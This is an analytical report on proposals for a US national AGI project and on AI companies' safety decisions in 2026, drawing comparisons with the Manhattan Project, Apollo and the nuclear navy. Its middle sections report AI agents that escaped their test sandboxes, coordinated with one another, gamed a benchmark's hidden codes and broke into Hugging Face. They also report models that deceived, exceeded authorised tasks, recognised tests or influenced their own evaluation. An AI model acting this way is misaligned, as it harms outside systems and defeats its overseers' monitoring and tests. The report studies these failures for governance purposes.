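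## Proposals for a national AI project

Operation Warp Speed left vaccine development to private companies. Some people want the US government to take a much larger role in AI by organising the development of AGI. By December 2026 the government had announced no such project, although a large federal programme is easy to mistake for one.

### A forecast and a recommendation

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies, to alarm Washington. The companies would then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move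 to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

Aschenbrenner presents a national AI project mainly as a prediction, but he also argues that it is necessary. He thinks private companies cannot keep their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command a technology with so much military power. He also expects competing companies to find it hard to slow down for safety. He is confident that start-ups would manage the dangers worse than a government would, but not that a government would manage them competently.

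His forecast still has time to come true, and political opinion has moved somewhat towards it. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the government take shares in AI companies, and that President Trump was also considering public stakes. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers (Fortune, 2026). In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for nationalization. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major new technology prompts such demands. But a government can own shares in a company without directing its research, and the main bills in Congress would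 regulate developers rather than merge them.

Aschenbrenner may also overestimate how much of an industry a government needs to control. Armed forces depend on electricity and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private suppliers and keep only the final military uses secret. They could treat AI the same way if a model becomes a weapon only after much further work with secret data. His case is stronger if a stolen model is dangerous without that work.

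In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission stressed partnership with industry but gave no specific investment plan, Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

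Axios (2025) asked the commissioners how they had weighed the danger of losing control of AGI. Mike Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His answer supports American over Chinese ownership, but gives no reason to think either government could control the system.

### Apollo as the model

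Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model, which was public and run by civilians. They argue that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI and push China into a race that the United States might lose, because China builds power stations and other infrastructure quickly. They also think AGI will be useful in many fields, so the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the one that invents it first.

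The proposed programme would teach people to use AI, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, build up data and energy supplies, and fund safety research. It would also include diplomacy with China.

This is a sensible list, but it does not closely resemble Apollo, which had one goal and a deadline. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, which worked on dozens of problems at once, is a closer match. Chessen and Martell also credit Apollo with innovation across society, whereas Kantor and Whalley found that its effects on manufacturing were modest. Apollo was also a race with a rival superpower, so naming an AI project after it might not reassure China.

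CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by an Army general and a defence researcher, keeps the wartime name but proposes a narrower role for the government. The Army would help to build and guard data centres and power plants, as it built and guarded the secret cities of the 1940s. The paper opposes isolating scientists, because the basic mathematics of AI is already public and progress depends on many companies. It also calls for the Army to manage what rivals believe about the effort, so that the effort does not speed up an arms race.

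### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, pays scientists to use AI in their research. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). It is not a project to build AGI, although Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" earlier in 2025 (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

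In July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The same day, the Department of Energy named 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project, on nuclear power, is worth $60 million over three years.

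Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the Energy Department chose the 278 from more than 5,000 applications. The article mistakenly ties the whole $5 billion to them. The 278 are the Energy Department's selections alone, while the $5 billion covers all the agencies, some of which are also contributing data and research facilities.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a further $159 million for 12 projects in October and gave the first year's total as 297 projects. The title may mislead, because the department uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI applied to science, such as a simulation of a fusion device or software for designing enzymes, rather than superintelligence in the usual sense.

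Genesis researchers use AI models that companies supply, so the mission is a customer of the leading developers rather than a competitor. It is also small for a crash programme. A project that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak would cost about $122 billion a year today, and the mission's $5 billion is 4 per cent of that. Zhang reports claims that the Energy Department diverted some of the money from other research, but Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes this.

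### How much computing a project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated how far a national project could speed up the growth of computing. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend heavily on more. They based that spending on NASA's peak budget in the Apollo years, about 0.8 per cent of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today.

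They multiplied three years of this spending by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of a training run:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10^10 × 8.64×10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^29

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracketed term accounts for a 30 per cent annual improvement in computing power per dollar. A dollar buys 2.2×10^10 operations per second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, and a less precise number format doubles their output.

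A projection of Nvidia's chip sales gave a similar estimate. By the end of 2027, American companies would own the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for about 3×10^29 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on 2×10^29 operations. A training run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the largest at the time, and would come roughly two years earlier than the trend implied.

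The close agreement between the two methods suggests that much of the money would arrive without a government project. The project would instead contribute by pooling the companies' chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would give it four to five times the computing power of the largest developer. Training computation had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling alone would save about a year.

They put the electricity needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could secure it, because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power stations in 2027 and the Defense Production Act would let officials give the project priority. The 7.4-gigawatt figure is probably the weakest part of the estimate. 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts at the power use they give for each chip. The lower figure depends on newer chips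 being much more efficient and on a utilisation rate of 40 per cent. Chips that are waiting for data still draw power, so the utilisation assumption may make the figure too low.

The original date is no longer realistic, because the calculation required about three years of spending and nearly a year and a half has passed without a project. Private companies have also raised money on a comparable scale. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised two-thirds of what a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share would cost, so public money would now add proportionately less. The electricity supply is still spread across separate sites. CSIS describes xAI's data centres around Memphis as gigawatt-scale, which is roughly a seventh of what Berg and Ho's single site would need.

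They also warned that some work must be done in sequence. Before a very large training run, developers do a series of smaller ones to find problems, and each takes time no matter how many chips they own. A war over Taiwan, which might have prompted the project, could also cut off the supply of chips.

### Seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven features to make a government project less dangerous if one goes ahead, and takes no position on whether it should. The table pairs each feature with an earlier failure it might have prevented.

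| Feature | What it involves | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular risk reports, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters | Senior officials never heard of the dispute over Challenger's seals |
| Pause protocols | Danger thresholds, and a safety case before work continues | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to refuse | The physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb had no vote |
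| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams that check the safety work and estimate the danger | NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 |
| Geopolitics division | Staff who track rivals and plan for crises | The Manhattan Project raced a German bomb programme that had dropped out |
| Verification project | Ways to check that countries keep to a treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on atomic inspections after 1945 |
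| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do research, with more checks as they speed it up | Inspectors could test Thresher's pipe joints only if they did not delay the ship |

The last pairing is loose, because no earlier programme built a machine that could take over its own research.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. They would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The power resembles the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line. One designated person would carry out the halt and have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A spy could abuse this power to slow the project, but only briefly.

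For less urgent disagreements, she points to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) process in which a panel of three people, ideally outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the complaint, and the objector can appeal. Her version would let a representative argue the case so the objector could remain anonymous. Such a panel has to resolve the dispute, whereas many government dissent channels only pass it on.

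The board would vote before a large training run, after its main stage, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model gained new permissions. Approving the riskier steps would take more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Her rules would therefore stop a project that a government had probably started in order to go faster, and a president might well override them.

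She proposes that Congress give the board its powers and that the president nominate its members and the Senate confirm them, much as they do for the NRC. President Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 suggests that this arrangement may not adequately protect members from removal.

### One project or several companies

Suppose five companies are each building AGI, and each has a 3 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.97^5). Merging them into a single project with the same 3 per cent risk would be much safer. But if that project moved faster, or if its leaders accepted more danger to beat China, its risk could rise above 14 per cent, making the merger more dangerous than five separate projects. Merging also reduces the risk less if the five companies use similar methods and would tend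 to fail for the same reason.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the main advantage of a single project is that it would have one set of thresholds for pausing. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. A project with no domestic rivals could pause without that risk at home, though it would still have foreign rivals.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more pessimistic and favour an international halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they judge that a US national project would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and a low risk of misuse. They judge that light regulation of private companies would carry a high risk of loss of control and misuse, and a medium risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule. They think a national project would keep AI away from terrorists but do little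 about misalignment, because countries would still be racing each other.

The security argument is partly right. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But government security did not keep the Manhattan Project's secrets from Soviet spies. Putting every company's best methods in one place would also give a spy more to steal. The government could provide vetting, intelligence and guards without merging the companies, and the Washington Examiner article that recommends a Warp Speed for AI proposes this kind of role.

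A single project would also lose some of the independent checking that five companies can provide by testing one another's ideas, so a wrong assumption could go unchallenged. The government could reduce this problem by paying for a second team, as Ord suggested for the Manhattan Project, but secrecy would make it harder to find qualified people outside the project.

Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful mainly as a warning about individual power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release a model that might harm millions. A national project would take that decision from the executives but might give it to the president instead. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and the military's own traditions to restrain the government, because these have lasted for centuries. He notes that AI companies'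 special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

Those restraints work only if somebody outside the project knows what it is doing. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project knowing almost nothing about it. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of a national AI project. Chessen and Martell think a secret project would concentrate power no matter who ran it.

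A national project could provoke rivals too. In 1942 the Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme after learning of other countries' work, and China would probably notice an American project that bought millions of chips. Aschenbrenner proposes offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own projects. Those countries would have to trust the United States to keep its promise once it had a decisive lead.

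### When money can buy progress

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how to tell when AGI is close enough for a crash programme to work. They point out that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on an atomic bomb in 1932 and still not had one by 1935, because physicists did not yet know enough to divide the problem into parts. By 1942, they could assign separate teams to enriching uranium, working metals and shaping explosives.

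Levin and Maas describe this as a difference in "surface area", or how much of a problem people can work on at once. If the next step is a single idea that nobody has had, hiring a thousand more researchers may not help much. Once the problem splits into well-defined parts, more money can speed up work on all of them simultaneously. States would then have a strong reason to race, and earlier agreements to cooperate could collapse quickly.

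A government can also misjudge when to start a national AI project. From 1983 to 1993 the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as a premature attempt at AGI.

In "Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas argued that AGI was probably not yet within reach of a crash programme. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although rich technology companies could have paid for it. They estimated that a Manhattan-scale effort would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered beyond private means. Anthropic alone raised slightly more than that in November 2026. The funding evidence now favours the view that AGI is within reach of a crash programme, but it does not prove that the remaining problems are well defined, because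 investors are buying a share of existing products as well as a chance at AGI.

*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online essay, imagines a well-funded project to build AGI that has the aims its developers intended. It argues that even 40 of the best AI scientists would probably not succeed within a few years, because nobody has a plan detailed enough for them to divide the work. It suggests that researchers use the time before such a project to narrow down the possible approaches.

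One reader replied that the theory behind the atomic bomb was far more advanced in 1942. Its designers mainly needed to know how much uranium-235 a bomb required and how fast a plant could separate it, and from these they could estimate the finishing date. If a bomb took 60 kilograms and a plant made 200 grams a day, the bomb would be ready in 300 days. This leaves out the difficulties of the plutonium bomb, but the uranium bomb worked without a full test. Nobody can make a similar estimate for misalignment, because nobody knows which results, or how many, would be enough.

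Some safety work, such as developing ways to verify a treaty, is much better defined. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests keeping this work outside the main project, where more people could join in because it would need less secrecy. Extra money would probably speed it up without making models more capable.

### Whether safety research can keep up

There are reasons to hope that safety research will become more productive in the final stage of advanced AI development. Researchers will be able to study the systems they worry about, and a clear demonstration of danger could bring in money and talent. AI systems could also do much of the research, and Barnett and Scher ask which safety problems a national project should have ready for them to work on. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* accepts that progress may look different at that stage, but is sceptical that research will become more productive.

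Speeding up safety research helps only if capability research speeds up by less. Suppose that, at the current pace, developers are four years from building a model that could escape control, and safety researchers are six years from knowing how to control it.

| Capability research speeds up | Safety research speeds up | Safety work done when the model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Not at all | 67% |
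| 4 times | 4 times | 67% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 4 times | All of it, six months early |

An equal speed-up leaves the safety work just as incomplete as before. It also leaves governments one year to respond instead of four.

AI assistance already seems to be speeding up capability research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

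METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, so the estimate is weak evidence that urgency makes people more inventive. Anthropic also achieved the acceleration without a government crash programme. The estimate makes Berg and Ho's figure of two years a less reliable guide to overall progress, since they counted only computing power.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. For example, an AI system can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and keep the best. It cannot search this way for a method of giving a model the right aims without a reliable test of those aims. A model that recognises tests could pass an unreliable one without having them. A national project would need to find a reliable test before AI could help much with that part of the work.

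## AI companies in 2026: safety decisions under competitive pressure

In 2026, with no national AI project, private companies decided for themselves when a model was too dangerous to train or release, while competing for customers and investors. The same questions apply to them as to NASA or the Navy: who could stop the work, on what evidence, and what happened after an accident?

### The break-in at Hugging Face

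In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software. Agents found flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

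Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of them already had their hidden codes, because the group had worked out how the test generated them. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would reject a code obtained by cheating, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

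Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some were impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the message board, and the company restarted the tests. Agents set up a new board the day the service came back. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the original board. Similarly, a warning about the Davis-Besse reactor had failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Apollo's rule for anomalies would have required OpenAI to explain the crash before running the tests again.

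Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help, as KQED reported. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI already had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It had also left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to see what the models could do. Removing safeguards is a reasonable way to measure ability, but monitoring the agents would hardly have changed the results. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim probably overstates how well they work.

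### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at the company. The first visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

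However, OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine and agreed the seven questions it could answer. These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were good enough. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report mentions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

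Unlike the commission on the Challenger accident, which could ask why NASA's managers had accepted damaged seals for years, METR could not ask the equivalent question about the warnings in May. The public therefore mostly has OpenAI's own account of them.

The transcripts were so long that the team relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity the team was investigating. If the model tends to excuse a certain kind of misbehaviour, it could both misbehave that way and overlook it in the transcripts, which would be a common-cause failure.

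### Pauses, subpoenas and a lawsuit

Right after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it later imposed a two-week pause on part of the training of models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

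OpenAI also changed the rule for stopping work. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as SUBSAFE does for submarines, although the staff involved still answer to OpenAI.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its other reason was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy. Eight days later, OpenAI described the changes as a response to both Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra.

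Anthropic took longer to announce a pause. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But by early September it had disclosed a several-week pause in training unreleased models (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

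Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that pauses alone loses customers, and one that continues while its rivals pause gains a lead. Each therefore continues, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to stop. Competition does not always prevent a pause, since two rivals paused within weeks of each other that summer without a binding agreement. But the pauses were short, and both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, which made pausing easier to explain to investors.

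State governments had stronger powers than METR. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. He called the hack one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

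OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other companies did have similar incidents. Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is fair, but it does not answer the charge that its safeguards were inadequate. A court could force OpenAI to produce evidence about the warnings in May, but probably long after the models involved are out of date.

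### The model OpenAI held back

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

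This was a real decision to stop. After Apollo 6 went badly, NASA loosened its condition for flying a crew, but OpenAI kept to its standard even though it was competing for customers. The decision may have delayed OpenAI by only a month or so, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The evidence behind the decision is harder to judge, because OpenAI both set the standard and ran the tests. It had good reason to hold back a model that misbehaved even under test conditions. A pass would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because models can recognise tests.

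A release decision also comes too late for some dangers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so release rules would not have applied to it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk (METR, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

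The argument from limited ability weakens as models improve, and METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests it may not hold for long.

The review shows why outsiders need access to confidential evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could not require Anthropic to act on its findings. The industry also relies heavily on METR, a small organisation that investigated OpenAI's accident, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and estimated the speed of Anthropic's research. If its methods have a blind spot, all three assessments could share it.

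### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve model-weight security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the decision. Such an early stop is unusual, since NASA redesigned its spacecraft and the Navy created SUBSAFE only after people had died, although Anthropic had also seen the events of that summer.

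Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). On that estimate, each week of delay postpones those capabilities by between a third and half of a day.

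Both judgements can be right. Amodei was describing how the delay hurts Anthropic in a close race. The forecasters care about when dangerous AI arrives, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in those terms. During the delay, Anthropic's rivals can keep working and its own smaller-scale research continues, as much of the work on Apollo did after the 1967 fire.

The delay could still make the next model much safer if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing progress so that work on the risks could keep up. Success would therefore mean better security and alignment by January. Outsiders can check this only if Anthropic says what standard it set and lets them see the evidence.

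### How long outside testers get

Some outside testers now get days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. The European Union's code of practice recommends at least twenty working days for external evaluation. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* found no company that appeared to have gone beyond this minimum.

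METR's work at OpenAI suggests that extra time can improve a report. Its team substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit, and corrected a mistake about what one of the agents' names meant. The team also gathered more data on those visits, so time alone does not explain the improvement.

Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a realistic test of cyberattack skills needs unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with fifty of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran it.

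Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that many of these problems arise because testers depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, would rather test models during training, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm before release. Earlier testing would have covered the model in the Hugging Face attack, but outside testers would need far more access than most have now.

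Time pressure affects the companies' own tests too. In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that were evaluating it. The company disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation. The Apollo essay proposes that a separate team, using a different model or no AI at all, should check any part of a test that the model under evaluation has worked on.

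### Safety policies that gave way

The main developers have published policies on which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how four of them handled these policies in 2025 and 2026. Her group, the Midas Project, tracks changes to the policies and is critical of the companies.

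The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its original policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it could not make such commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

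This differs somewhat from the normalisation of deviance at NASA, which relaxed its standards because earlier flights had gone well, because Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for relaxing its own. Karnofsky also has a point, because staff have a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if that finding triggers a ruinous penalty. But removing the penalty also removes the promise to stop. Anthropic was still willing to stop, as it showed by pausing some training that summer and delaying more in November, but its policy no longer required it to.

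The dispute at Google was about what counts as a new model. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model, which the timing supports but does not prove.

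xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a clear limit in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That is a weak excuse, because people let coding agents act on their computers, where a lie about what an agent has done can cause real damage.

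OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable at cyberattacks. Critics said OpenAI's policy at the time required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that classification. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. After the break-in that summer, it promised to extend the policy to cover training as well as release.

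### Which older practices the companies follow

The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. High-reliability organisations handle small failures in a similar way. The table compares this and other practices from the older programmes with the companies' conduct in 2026.

| Practice | Status | Conduct in 2026 |
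|---|---|---|
| Stopping work after a bad result | Present | OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, and OpenAI held back a model |
| Explaining a failure before resuming | Partial | OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding the crash, but was more careful in August |
| Making those who want to continue prove it is safe | Partial | OpenAI requires this when its monitors raise the most serious alarms |
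| Recording and investigating small failures | Partial | Companies published some incidents, but METR was still asking for systematic records |
| Outside review | Partial | METR saw confidential evidence, on terms the companies agreed to |
| An independent body that can refuse a release | Missing | No American regulator has to approve a frontier model |

Anthropic has gone some way to strengthen outside review. In September it gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), including a desk, an access badge and a laptop (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*). Their role resembles that of the representatives Naval Reactors keeps at shipyards. But those representatives report to an admiral with legal authority over the reactors, while access alone does not give an evaluator the power to stop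 a training run.

There are some signs that governments have binding power over AI companies. Vonk also mentions that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 model withdrawn in June. His blog is weak evidence for such an important event, and withdrawing one model is different from having to approve every release. In 2025 OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The state can enforce the agreement, but the committee is part of the company it reviews.

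Some executives want the law to go further. According to the contents listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's November essay proposes compulsory risk assessments and audits, evaluators inside every company, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Legal duties on every American developer would reduce the disadvantage that Kaplan complained of, but would not bind foreign rivals.

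Gallagher argues that audits are not enough if companies write the rules they are audited against. Under California's law, a company can publish a weak policy and follow it, and the maximum fine for a violation is only $1 million. She suggests copying American accounting, in which an expert non-profit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees its work. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical rules. An expert body could partly address this concern by revising its standards faster than Congress can pass a law, but Congress would still have to give someone the power to enforce them.

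## What the programmes had in common and where AI development differs

AI companies could adopt some older safety practices immediately, such as letting an official who is not responsible for the schedule stop a release. Other practices worked because people knew what they were building and how it could fail, or because one government controlled the materials. The table compares these conditions across the programmes.

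| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Space Shuttle | Nuclear navy | Nuclear power | Warp Speed | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear finish | A working bomb | A landing and safe return | None | None | None | An authorised vaccine | None agreed |
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For narrow tasks |
| Theory that predicts failure | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
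| Tests that resemble use | Plutonium bomb only | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Parts only | Yes, except for rare harms | Doubtful |
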